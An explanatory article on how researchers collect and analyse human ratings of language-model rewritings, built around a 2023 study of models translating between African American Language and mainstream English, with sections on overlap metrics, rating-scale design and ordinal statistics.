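# Human ratings of model-generated text for human-likeness, dialect, meaning and tone

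## The four ratings, shown in one study

Human ratings of model-generated text are scores that readers give to the output of a language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words from patterns in large amounts of existing writing. Researchers collect these ratings to measure properties of the text that software cannot easily count. They often do so when a model has been asked to rewrite a text in another dialect or style. Readers then judge whether the result reads as if a person wrote it, fits the intended dialect, and keeps the meaning and tone of the original.

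In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) asked for all four judgements. The team of computer scientists, linguists and social work researchers wanted to know how well the language models of the time handled African American Language (AAL). They published the wording of their questions along with the average scores.

### Varieties and rewritings

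A language variety is a systematic form of a language shared by a group of speakers, and a dialect is one kind of variety. AAL is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some other people. Its speakers can leave out a form of *to be* ("she at work") and can use an unchanged *be* for something that happens regularly ("he be running"). The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", after a Californian school board's decision to recognise it set off a national argument.

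The variety is called African American English, African American Vernacular English and, increasingly, African American Language (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*). Mainstream US English is the variety that American schools teach. Deas and colleagues call it White Mainstream English because the more familiar term, "Standard American English", implies that other varieties fall short of a standard.

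The source text is the text that a person or model has to rewrite. A rewriting, which Deas and colleagues call a "counterpart", is a version of the source text in another variety or style that should have the same meaning.

### The texts and the models

Deas and colleagues started with AAL that people had actually spoken or written: tweets, interviews with AAL speakers from a linguistic archive, posts and comments from a Reddit forum in threads reserved for Black users and other users of colour, hip-hop lyrics, and transcripts of focus groups about grief in Harlem. They chose a range of sources because AAL varies with region and situation. They also favoured texts with many AAL features, which they found using search patterns for words such as *ain't* and for missing forms of *to be*. Some of the texts still contain no AAL features.

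Four annotators then wrote a mainstream version of each text. Two were linguistics students, one was a computer science student and one was a social work scientist, and all four identified as AAL speakers. They were instructed to stay as close as possible to the original meaning and tone, keep profanity, and avoid unnecessary changes. The team dropped texts with no reasonable mainstream equivalent, which left 346 pairs averaging about 16 words in each version.

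The models translated in both directions, from the AAL originals into mainstream English and from the annotators' mainstream versions into AAL. Readers rated the output of four models. Three were from OpenAI, namely GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The other was Flan-T5, a smaller model that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 72 of the pairs. The OpenAI models were told only to translate from one variety into the other, because Deas and colleagues wanted to see what they did by default. The people and the OpenAI models therefore had different instructions, since nobody told GPT-4 to keep the swearing.

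### Why word overlap cannot replace readers

Paying people to read is slow. The usual automatic alternative compares the model's output with a reference, a person's rewriting that researchers treat as the correct answer. ROUGE-1, one of the measures Deas and colleagues used, scores the overlap in individual words between the two texts from 0 to 100.

Counting the words a text shares with a reference can mislead. Suppose the source text is *she at work* and the reference is *She is at work*. An unchanged copy of the source contains three of the reference's four words. *She is at church* also contains three, though its meaning is wrong, while *Right now she's on the job* keeps the meaning but shares only one word.

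The same thing happens at scale, because a text and its rewriting in a neighbouring dialect share most of their words. Deas and colleagues calculated that a system would get a ROUGE-1 score of 77.4 by returning the source text unchanged. No model beat that when writing AAL. GPT-4 reached 67.7, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT about 56. When writing mainstream English, only the fine-tuned Flan-T5 beat the copy, with 80.3. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context and so gives some credit for synonyms, hardly distinguished the copy and the models. For mainstream English, the copy scored 53.1 and the models between 53.5 and 54.4.

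Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, explain why this is a general fault. A similarity score does not take into account which changes the rewriter was supposed to make, so it penalises a successful change of style as it does a content error. Many researchers had trusted such scores because they seemed to correlate with human ratings. On existing collections of rated rewritings, the average correlation between readers' ratings of content preservation and BLEU, another overlap measure, was 0.57 when BLEU compared the output with the source text. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Pauli and colleagues suspected that the good rewritings in those collections happened to resemble their sources.

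To test this, they built 500 rewritings. For each source text, one version changed the style heavily but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped or missing fact. Three people rated each rewriting. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings fell to −0.17 over the whole set, and to −0.82 on the part where the task was to change the sentiment of news headlines. On that part, BLEU fairly consistently gave a higher score to the version with the error. Comparing rewritings with a reference instead of the source does not seem to solve the problem. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.10 to 0.19 between reference-based BLEU and human ratings of content preservation.

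A language model can also do the rating. In Pauli and colleagues' test, a large model that was given the intended style produced scores that had a correlation of 0.82 with the human scores, far above any overlap measure, which makes it a serious alternative to human readers on this task. But Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have justified such model judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings, so any fault in the human ratings also weakens the case for replacing them.

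### The four questions

For the human part of the study, Deas and colleagues randomly sampled 100 texts, along with their human and model versions. The annotators who had written the mainstream versions served as raters, but none rated any version of a text they had rewritten themselves. They scored the human versions alongside the model output, without labels showing which was which. Human text used this way is called a human baseline. It shows what score competent human writing gets from these raters on these questions, which may be well below the maximum.

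Raters saw an original text and one version of it, and answered four Likert-type questions, which have a short ordered scale of answers.

| Rating | Question | Answers, scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | "Is the interpretation more likely generated by a human or language model?" | very likely a model; likely a model; neutral; likely a human; very likely a human |
| Dialect match | "How well does the interpretation resemble AAL?" | completely unlike AAL; unlike AAL; neutral; like AAL; completely like AAL |
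| Meaning preservation | "How well does the interpretation reflect the meaning of the original text?" | completely inaccurate; inaccurate; neutral; accurate; completely accurate |
| Tone preservation | "How well does the counterpart accurately reflect the tone" of the source? | completely inaccurate; inaccurate; neutral; accurate; completely accurate |

For versions in mainstream English, the dialect question named that variety instead. Deas and colleagues did not define "meaning" or "tone" for the raters, to avoid biasing their judgements and to let them apply their own understanding.

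### The scores

The table gives the mean ratings that Deas and colleagues published. Each rating has one row for texts in AAL and one for texts in mainstream English.

| Rating | Rated text is in | People (baseline) | Flan-T5, fine-tuned | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | AAL | 3.66 | 4.01 | 2.65 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| Human-likeness | mainstream | 3.82 | 3.56 | 3.50 | 3.62 | 3.51 |
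| Dialect match | AAL | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 4.09 | 4.05 |
| Dialect match | mainstream | 4.99 | 3.61 | 4.62 | 4.67 | 4.74 |
| Meaning | AAL | 4.51 | 4.79 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
| Meaning | mainstream | 4.53 | 4.45 | 3.72 | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Tone | AAL | 4.55 | 4.83 | 4.07 | 4.11 | 4.65 |
| Tone | mainstream | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.04 | 4.19 | 4.21 |

The scores for texts written by people are the baseline for the other scores. On human-likeness, those texts scored only 3.82 out of 5, so GPT-4's mainstream texts, at 3.51, were about 0.3 points below the baseline.

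The baseline also differs between the two varieties. It consists of the annotators' rewritings in the mainstream rows, but of the original tweets, lyrics and interview excerpts in the AAL rows, where raters compared these originals with the annotators' mainstream versions. No one in the study rewrote mainstream English into AAL, so there is no human rewriting to compare with the models' AAL.

Flan-T5's scores show why one rating is not enough. It has the highest model scores for meaning and tone in both varieties, and on AAL it beats the human baseline. But it also has the lowest dialect score for mainstream English, 3.61 compared with 4.99 for people. This is probably because it changed very little of the source text, which preserves the meaning but doesn't produce the target dialect. Its AAL output had almost the same ROUGE-1 score as a plain copy, and some of its outputs shown in the paper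 repeat the source word for word.

### What Deas and colleagues concluded

Deas and colleagues concluded that the models produce AAL less convincingly than they produce mainstream English, and that they lose meaning and tone when they interpret AAL to rewrite it in mainstream English. The team uses "interpret" to mean accurately encoding a text's meaning and features, and makes no claim about cognition. For each of the four ratings, the difference between the two varieties was statistically significant for at least two of the models.

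The evidence for the conclusion about meaning is good. All three OpenAI models scored lower on meaning in mainstream English than in AAL, while the human baseline was nearly the same, at 4.53 and 4.51. GPT-4 scored 0.57 points below people in mainstream English and slightly above them in AAL. Overlap scores would have suggested the opposite, since every model had a higher ROUGE-1 score in mainstream English.

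Another possible explanation is that the models were removing offensive words. GPT-4 removed 84 per cent of the words on a list of offensive terms when it wrote mainstream English, and a reader might well mark that down as lost meaning. Deas and colleagues therefore split the texts into those with and without such words. GPT-4's gap in meaning between the two varieties was 1.29 points for texts with offensive words and 0.56 for texts without them, so removing these words may explain part of the gap, but much of it remains. The team also found clear misinterpretations when they read the output. For example, the models handled *ain't* and double negation, but not the AAL use of *it* where mainstream English has *there*.

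The claim that models produce AAL less convincingly has weaker support. It holds for the OpenAI models on human-likeness, even after allowing for the baseline. GPT-3 was 1.01 points below people in AAL and 0.32 below them in mainstream English, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The claim mostly does not hold on dialect match. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored lower in AAL than in mainstream English, but the difference was larger for human texts. Both models scored marginally above genuine AAL and about 0.3 points below human mainstream English. One reason human texts scored lower in AAL may be that some of the originals had few AAL features. It is also much easier to recognise a text as completely mainstream than to decide how strongly sixteen words of a tweet resemble AAL.

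These results all come from 2023 models, which newer ones have long since replaced. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American participants generally rated AAL passages from three later models as equal to or better than the human originals, both for AAL features and for sounding like something a Black American might say. Those models were continuing texts rather than rewriting them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a Gemini 3 model to translate more than 17,000 AAL tweets into mainstream English, a task Deas and colleagues had given to their annotators. The model then translated the results back into AAL as a check on the content.

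De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.91 out of 1 at detecting five grammatical features of AAL in conversations. But when the study's three model set-ups continued those conversations without being asked to use AAL, only 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of their turns contained any of these features, compared with 14 per cent of the speakers' real turns.

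### Reliability and validity

Deas and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for their annotators' rewritings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means that annotators working separately on the same AAL text worded their mainstream versions in much the same way. The paper's text and appendices contain no agreement figure for the ratings. The figure for the rewritings can't show how well the raters agreed, because two people may translate a tweet almost identically and still disagree about whether GPT-4's version sounds human. Some of the rated examples have half-point scores, which suggests that at least two people rated them and that the team could have calculated agreement. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports agreement for a similar judgement, with a figure of 0.61 among AAL speakers who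 rated how realistic a model's AAL was on a scale of 0 to 10.

The gap matters because agreement is evidence of reliability, one of two properties that any rating needs. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between texts or systems and not error. The usual model treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, which gives

reliability = variance of the true scores ÷ variance of the observed scores.

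If the scores for a set of texts have a variance of 1.0, and real differences between the texts account for 0.6 of it, the reliability is 0.6. The other 0.4 comes from chance factors such as a tired rater or a hasty reading. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, so they estimate reliability by having several people rate the same texts, or by having the same people rate them twice.

A rating is valid if it measures the property it is named after. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives the example of a measure of dialect diversity that covers only a few of the major dialects. Such a measure has a validity problem however carefully people apply it. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random error, which makes repeated measurements differ and so lowers reliability, from systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction and so lowers validity. A rating can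 therefore be reliable without being valid. If all four raters had taken spelling mistakes as proof of a human author, their human-likeness scores would have agreed but would have measured spelling instead.

Each mean in the table is taken over many texts, which cancels much of the random error, so a mean can be fairly stable even where single ratings are not. The 0.57-point gap between GPT-4 and people on meaning in mainstream English is unlikely to be due to a few chance ratings. The 0.09-point lead of ChatGPT over genuine AAL on dialect match could easily be, and the table gives no margins of error that would settle it. Averaging over more texts does not reduce systematic error.

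The undefined words matter for both properties. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in which researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all, and they warn that raters may then understand a criterion differently from the people who set it. Deas and colleagues had a reason to leave "meaning" and "tone" undefined, since their raters knew AAL and an outside definition might have overridden that knowledge. But if GPT-4 dropped the profanity when rewriting a text, one rater might count this as a change of tone and leave the meaning score at 5, while another might lower both scores. The published means would not show how each rater had scored the text.

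## Writing the rating scale: wording, labels and number of points

### Likert scales and single questions

Deas and colleagues measured each property with one question. Researchers often call such a question a Likert scale, but the scale that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932 was a set of related statements about one attitude. People marked how far they agreed with each statement, and the researcher added up or averaged their answers. The four questions about AAL are Likert-type items, the term Syiem and Velloso (2026) use in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* for questions that don't belong to such a set.

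Asking only one question makes a rating less reliable. Suppose a rating has a reliability of 0.6, so that error accounts for 0.4 of a total variance of 1.0. If raters instead answered four equally good questions about the same property, with unrelated errors, averaging the answers would cut the error variance to 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1 and raise the reliability to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

A set of questions can also include reversed statements, which help correct for people who tend to agree with whatever they read. These people will agree both that a text sounds natural and that it sounds forced, and the two errors cancel out when the researcher reverses the score for the second statement.

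Averaging over many texts and raters recovers part of the loss. But if the wording distorts every answer, a researcher who asked only one question can't detect the distortion by comparing answers to different questions.

Adding up answers makes sense only if the questions measure the same property. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, raters judged six statements about each passage, including that it "contains AAE features" and that it is "like someone mocking AAE". The team analysed each statement separately. This was sensible because a passage can be full of such features and still read as mockery. Adding up Deas and colleagues' four ratings would also be a mistake, because Flan-T5's high scores for meaning would partly hide its failure to change the dialect.

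### The PersonaFactory questions

The questionnaire in *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) differs from that of Deas and colleagues in almost every design choice. *PersonaFactory* describes a system that rewrites messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users, each with their own typing style. Doan and colleagues prepared one form for each of 60 languages, with up to ten texts in each of four parts. The raters are unpaid AI experts who rate only language varieties they know well.

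| Part | What raters see | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meaning preservation | An original message and its rewriting | "Does the rewrite preserve the meaning of the original?" | From 1, "meaning changed", up to 5, "meaning fully preserved" |
| B: style fidelity | A description of a typing style and a message | "How well does the message match the described style, without caricature?" | From 1, "poor match / stereotyped", up to 5, "faithful and plausible" |
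| C: human or model | One message, by a person or a model | "Was this text written by a real human being?" | Yes, no or skip, then confidence from 1, "guessing", up to 5, "very confident" |
| D: linguistic plausibility | One short message | "Is this plausible as something a real speaker would write?" | From 1, "implausible / caricature", up to 5, "fully plausible" |

Doan and colleagues never combine the four parts into one score. In one item from the English form for Part A, the original is a formal question about technology and learning Urdu outside South Asia, while the rewrite is almost all lower case and opens "hep i was wondering". A rater can give the rewrite a 5 for meaning even if they dislike its style.

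Part C asks a double question, because raters must judge both authorship and quality with one answer. The full "yes" answer describes the text "as authentic and readable as typical messages written by real users". Real people often send garbled messages to chatbots, and a rater who is sure that a person wrote such a message but finds it hard to read has no accurate answer to give. The "no" answer has a similar problem, since it mentions "odd wording", which is also common in human writing. Part C's wording follows an earlier study, which makes comparison with that study easier. Raters chose "yes" for 59 per cent of the model's rewritings. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the wording, this result is evidence that the texts seemed human and does not measure how well raters detect models. Separate questions about authorship and readability would have avoided the double question.

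Part B combines two judgements in a less obvious way. A message can miss a described style by ignoring it or by piling up stereotyped features until it becomes a caricature. Both faults belong at the bottom of the scale, so developers can't tell from a score of 1 whether to strengthen the style or tone it down. The question still has an advantage over one that asks only how well the message matches the style, because raters might give a caricature a 5 on that question.

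### Statements, points and labels

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* has raters respond to a statement, while both questionnaires above use direct questions. A statement invites agreement and can confuse certainty with degree. For example, a rater who finds exactly one AAE feature in a passage can strongly agree that it "contains AAE features". The question "How well does the interpretation resemble AAL?" comes closer to what Deas and colleagues wanted to know. The answers to their human-likeness question, from "very likely a model" to "very likely a human", record how sure the rater is, because a text either has a human author or doesn't.

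Rating scales in this field usually have five points, though three, four, six and seven are also common. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, compared a yes-or-no choice with five degrees of agreement. Three people judged each of a language model's 360 answers to written questions in both formats, and the team repeated everything on three different weekdays. The number of points had little effect on how stable the model's score was from day to day, and neither did the choice between averaging the ratings of each answer and taking the majority view. Five points with averaging was slightly more stable.

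The number of ratings per text mattered more. Khashabi and colleagues compared two ways of spending the same budget by repeatedly drawing samples from their data. One rating for each of 360 answers gave a noticeably steadier score than three ratings for each of 120. The arithmetic shows why. If texts differ with a variance of 0.6 and each rating adds an independent error of 0.4, the variance of the overall mean is

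- 0.6 ÷ 360 + 0.4 ÷ 360 = 0.0028 with one rating for each of 360 texts
- 0.6 ÷ 120 + 0.4 ÷ 360 = 0.0061 with three ratings for each of 120 texts.

If only one person rates each text, a study can't calculate agreement between raters, so it can have several people rate a small shared portion. The result for two-point and five-point scales may not carry over to dialect or tone. A yes-or-no choice loses little when rating answers to factual questions, which are often simply right or wrong, but a rewritten text can easily keep half of the original's tone.

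An odd number of points leaves room for a neutral midpoint. On a human-likeness scale, "neutral" clearly means that the rater can't tell, but its meaning is much less clear on a scale for meaning preservation. Deas and colleagues placed "neutral" between "inaccurate" and "accurate", but a rewriting can't be neutrally accurate. Raters might give the same score, a 3, because half of the meaning survives, because the main point survives but a detail is wrong, or because the original was too obscure to judge.

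Middle scores also tend to be the least stable. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems, where people rate things like films. In one study, 65 per cent of users changed their ratings when asked again after a short interval, and other work found that people are more consistent at the extremes than in the middle. An even number of points removes the midpoint and makes undecided raters pick a side, which is no better if they can't tell. It seems better to keep the midpoint, describe it in terms of what the rewriting has lost, and give people who can't judge a separate option.

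Doan and colleagues let raters skip any text, and in Part D raters can also report personal information or offensive content. Unsure raters who can't skip have to guess, and if they choose the midpoint they pull every system's mean towards 3. But people probably skip the difficult texts most often, so the remaining scores may cover only the easier ones. A study that allows skipping therefore needs to report how often raters skipped each system's texts.

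An anchor is a label, description or example that defines a point on the scale for raters. Deas and colleagues labelled all five points, and Doan and colleagues labelled only the ends. Full labels give a score of 4 a meaning that readers of the study can look up, but they don't make the steps equal. The step from "accurate" to "completely accurate" could be as small as one lost nuance, while the step from "neutral" to "accurate" might cover most of the message. When only the ends have labels, raters may space the points more evenly, but each rater must decide alone what a 2 or a 4 means.

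### Whether to define the terms

Leaving terms undefined, as Deas and colleagues did, makes the most sense when researchers want to measure the rater's own knowledge. If they define AAL by a list of grammatical features, raters may count features instead of asking whether anyone would say the sentence. Raters would probably agree with each other more, but their ratings would measure how well the text matches the list.

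Raters can interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from research on image labelling, where "Is there a dog in this image?" becomes ambiguous if the image shows a toy dog, a wolf or a dog that is half out of the picture. They suggest having some workers look for ambiguous cases and others label a few of them to serve as examples, then giving the main group the revised instructions. They also warn that people can't remember instructions that are too long, which slows them down and lowers agreement.

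Some evidence suggests that definitions help. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used restaurant descriptions that people had rated twice. Agreement was higher the second time, when new raters received more detailed instructions. But these raters had clearer definitions, guidance and training all at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the definitions alone.

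Raters can find criteria unclear even when they are given definitions. Popp, Keck and colleagues defined all ten of their criteria in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, but participants still complained that "readability" and "fluency" overlapped, and 45 per cent had trouble judging whether a text was honest. Honesty was defined as correctness, relevance, completeness and keeping to the source, but participants took it to depend on the author's intentions, which they couldn't know. A definition this far from ordinary usage may leave raters to choose between two meanings.

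For dialect rewriting, a reasonable compromise is to settle the known borderline cases and leave the rest to the raters. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* is an example. Under its guidelines, raters ignore capital letters and punctuation, and choose the continuation that sounds more like the same person, whether or not they like it better. A separate question about exaggeration includes examples, such as dialect features piled up or used incorrectly, but the guidelines don't list which features count as correct. In Deas and colleagues' study, one sentence on whether lost profanity counts as a change of meaning, tone or both would have settled an important case and hardly overridden anyone's knowledge of AAL.

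Researchers can also break a large judgement into small ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this for checking summaries. Raters mark which facts from a reference appear in the summary, and a program adds them up. The method suits meaning better than tone, because a reader usually senses sarcasm or warmth from the whole text.

### Rating, ranking and choosing

Raters can compare texts instead of scoring them one at a time. They can choose the better of two texts (pairwise comparison), put several in order (ranking), or pick only the best and worst of a small group, which score +1 and −1 (best-worst scaling).

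Comparisons largely avoid rater severity, a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others give to the same texts. A harsh rater and a generous one can disagree about every score and still choose the same winner. But the winner may still be poor. Raters could prefer GPT-4's AAL to GPT-3's when both are unconvincing, and researchers would only find this out by including human texts. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since n texts make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and researchers have to compare each new system with the old ones. Khashabi and colleagues chose scores for their public rankings so that they could add new systems over time.

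Popp and colleagues compared six methods of evaluating the same texts. Four were quantitative: a five-point rating, best-worst scaling, pairwise comparison, and a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text met each criterion. The other two were spoken and written comments. Four models each produced 20 answers to a question about a workplace web page, and the team used the best and worst from each model. Twenty people took part, five for each quantitative method.

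| Method | Average time (minutes) | People needed to compare the four models | Estimated cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 32 | 169 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 33 | 382 | 2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 285 | 2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | 3,673 |

GPT-4 came first overall with every method and Mistral 7B came last. Luminous-Base beat Llama 2 in the pairwise comparison, but Llama 2 was ahead with the other three methods. Popp and colleagues conclude that the choice of method can influence the result. That may be true, but a different group of five people used each method, so differences between the groups could easily explain the change in ranking. The team also says that the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

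The cost estimates have the same weakness, because they rest on the number of people each method would need, and that number depends on effects measured in these small groups. The times are more trustworthy. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and three of the five people who compared them found the work tedious or exhausting. Spoken comments were valuable because participants often needed the task explained before they could complete it, and few online studies have a supervisor in the room to do that.

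The better method may also depend on the property being rated. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking with seven-point ratings of automatic summaries. Ranking was more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, where most summaries had none and received the top score of 7, so there was little to rank. Ranking could also lose its advantage for meaning preservation as models improve, because raters can't usefully rank five rewritings that all keep the whole meaning.

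### Ordinal and interval data

Scores from a Likert-type question may be ordinal rather than interval data. Ordinal data have an order but no known distances, like the places in a race, while interval data have equal steps, like degrees Celsius. "Accurate" is better than "neutral", but nobody knows whether the gap between them is the same as the gap between "neutral" and "inaccurate". *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) traces the distinction between ordinal and interval data to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose four levels of measurement most psychology students still learn.

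An invented example shows why this matters. Two systems each rewrite ten texts, and a rater scores them for meaning.

| Answer | System A | System B | Usual score | Wide top step | Wide step below neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely inaccurate | 0 texts | 1 text | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | 0 texts | 2 texts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 texts | 0 texts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate | 10 texts | 0 texts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
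| Completely accurate | 0 texts | 7 texts | 5 | 6 | 5 |

With the usual scores, both systems have a mean of exactly 4.0, even though B gets three out of ten texts wrong and A gets none wrong. If "completely accurate" is a big step up and is scored 6, B has the higher mean, 4.7 to 4.0. If the big step is between "inaccurate" and "neutral", A has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.7. All three sets of scores keep the answers in the same order, and the ratings can't show which set is right.

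Similar means can hide differences in real results too. In the interim results of the PersonaFactory study, the mean rating was 3.63 for style fidelity and 3.64 for linguistic plausibility. But the plausibility ratings were more spread out, with 20.4 per cent at 1 or 2, against 16.6 per cent for style. Doan and colleagues report these shares alongside the means, which takes one extra column and lets readers see how often the output fails badly.

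Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that averaged ratings can rank systems in the opposite order to people's preferences. This can happen even if raters see the steps on the scale as equally spaced, because a whole-number scale discards the values between steps. Suppose a rater values texts between 0 and 5 and rounds each value up to a whole number. System X's two texts are both worth 3.0, so each scores 3. System Y's are worth 2.1 and 3.1, so they score 3 and 4. The rater values X's texts more on average (3.0 to 2.6), but Y gets the higher mean score (3.5 to 3.0).

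Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such a reversal is possible only when the true averages differ by less than one point. Nearly every gap in Deas and colleagues' results is that small. Still, a reversal requires the rounding to favour one system consistently, and much of the rounding error probably cancels out over a hundred varied texts.

Another objection is that raters use the scale differently. One may use only the top and another only the bottom, so their average reflects these habits. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend finer, continuous scales, with examples of the best and worst possible outputs to fix the ends. They think this can work for translation, where people broadly agree on what a correct output is, but not for open-ended writing such as stories. Dialect rewriting is closer to translation, at least for judging meaning.

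For open-ended writing, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to compare whole systems. A rater reads several texts from two systems and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one is the better writer. In a test, 90 online workers used both this method and five-point ratings to judge stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model would tie. The new method produced all five, while averaged ratings produced two and ranked the largest model above the human writers.

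This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The five expected results are assumptions based on model size and an earlier study, so nobody knows whether they describe these workers' real preferences. The ratings did put every larger model ahead of the next smaller one, though two of those gaps were not statistically significant. The lead over the human writers was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a shortage of raters because they calculate that their tests were almost certain to detect differences of the size they observed. That calculation is hard to reconcile with the two differences that were not significant. Their own method estimates how likely one system is to be better, but not by how much.

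### Testing whether a difference is real

Most researchers treat ordinal ratings as interval data. Sönning (2024), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, reviewed 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals and found that the vast majority of those with rating data turned the answers into numbers, almost always equally spaced. In research on generated text, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers did the same.

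The usual next step is a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. The test assumes

- that the steps of the scale are equal, since otherwise the means have no clear interpretation
- that the errors roughly follow a bell curve
- that each rating is independent of the others, apart from any deliberate pairing.

Dependence between ratings is usually a bigger problem than non-normality, because the means of many ratings are close to normally distributed even when single ratings aren't. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* scored its answers from −2 to +2 and compared means with t-tests. No annotator or text appeared in both of the samples being compared. But 228 people supplied 8,654 judgements, about 38 each, and a severe rater gives lower scores across all 38. A test that treats these 38 judgements as independent will underestimate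 the uncertainty in the results.

Some researchers defend the common practice. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) relies on methodologists who call such tests "perfectly appropriate" for Likert scales. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers still disagree about this for Likert scales in the original sense, which add up answers to several questions, but largely agree that methods that assume equal steps are unsuitable for single questions. But in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted 84 uses of t-tests on ordinal data and ten uses of the method they recommend.

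That method is ordinal regression. It assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of the text and that cut-off points, or thresholds, turn the impression into one of the available answers. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and the analysis estimates their positions from the data, so the steps don't have to be equal. In the version that Howcroft and Rieser use, the probability of a score k is

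P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − m) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − m), where m = system + rater + text.

Here τₖ is the threshold between the scores k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the lowest score the second term is 0, and for the highest score the first term is 1. The researchers want to estimate the system term. The rater term accounts for how severely each rater scores, and the text term accounts for source texts that are hard for every system.

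Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 1. An average rater has a 16 per cent chance of giving a 5 to an average text from a system with a value of 0. For a better system, with a value of 0.5, the chance rises to 31 per cent, but a severe rater with a value of −0.5 lowers it to 16 per cent again. If the severe rater judged the better system and the average rater judged the other, a simple average would make the two systems look equally good. Ordinal regression can separate the effect of the rater from that of the system, as long as each rater has judged texts from several systems.

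Howcroft and Rieser tested the benefit of ordinal regression by simulation. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings, used them to generate artificial experiments with known differences between two systems, and counted how often each method detected the difference. Ordinal regression always did better than a comparable model that assumed equal steps, and was about as sensitive with 50 texts as the other model was with 100. The comparison somewhat favours ordinal regression, since an ordinal model produced the artificial data.

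No method of analysis can make up for too few ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated what differences typical rating studies can detect, using models that account for variation among raters and texts. Even when ratings varied little, a study of 100 texts needed at least ten ratings per text to reliably detect a difference of 5 per cent of the scale's length. That is 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, more than twice ChatGPT's lead over genuine AAL on dialect match. Ordinal regression also requires every individual rating, labelled by rater and text, so other researchers can't apply it to a published table of means.

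## Human-likeness: judging whether a person wrote the text

### Four meanings of "human-like"

Good wording and careful statistics are of little use if it is unclear what a question measures. This is a particular problem for human-likeness, because researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- belief, or how strongly a reader thinks that a person wrote the text
- detection, or how well readers can tell human text from machine text
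- naturalness (also called fluency), or how much the text reads like something a speaker of the language would say or write
- statistical resemblance, or how closely countable features such as sentence length and word choice match those of human writing.

Deas and colleagues' question measures whether raters believe a person wrote the text, and the term human-likeness is best kept for that belief. Human-likeness differs from naturalness. *Can u snd teh recipie agian* is hardly natural English, but most readers would guess that a person typed it. A flawless paragraph on the causes of inflation may be natural and still make readers suspect that a model wrote it.

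Doan and colleagues found a similar split when they used language models as judges. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, accepted 94 per cent of real users' messages as natural but only about 83 per cent of PersonaFactory's rewritings, and called the rest caricatures. In another test, with different messages, the same model chose which of two texts read more like something a real person had typed. It preferred the rewriting in 51 per cent of cases and the real message in 27.5 per cent. In the remaining cases, its choice changed with the order of the texts. The rewritings contained greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than the real messages. These features apparently made the text seem human in a direct comparison, but overdone when the question mentioned caricature.

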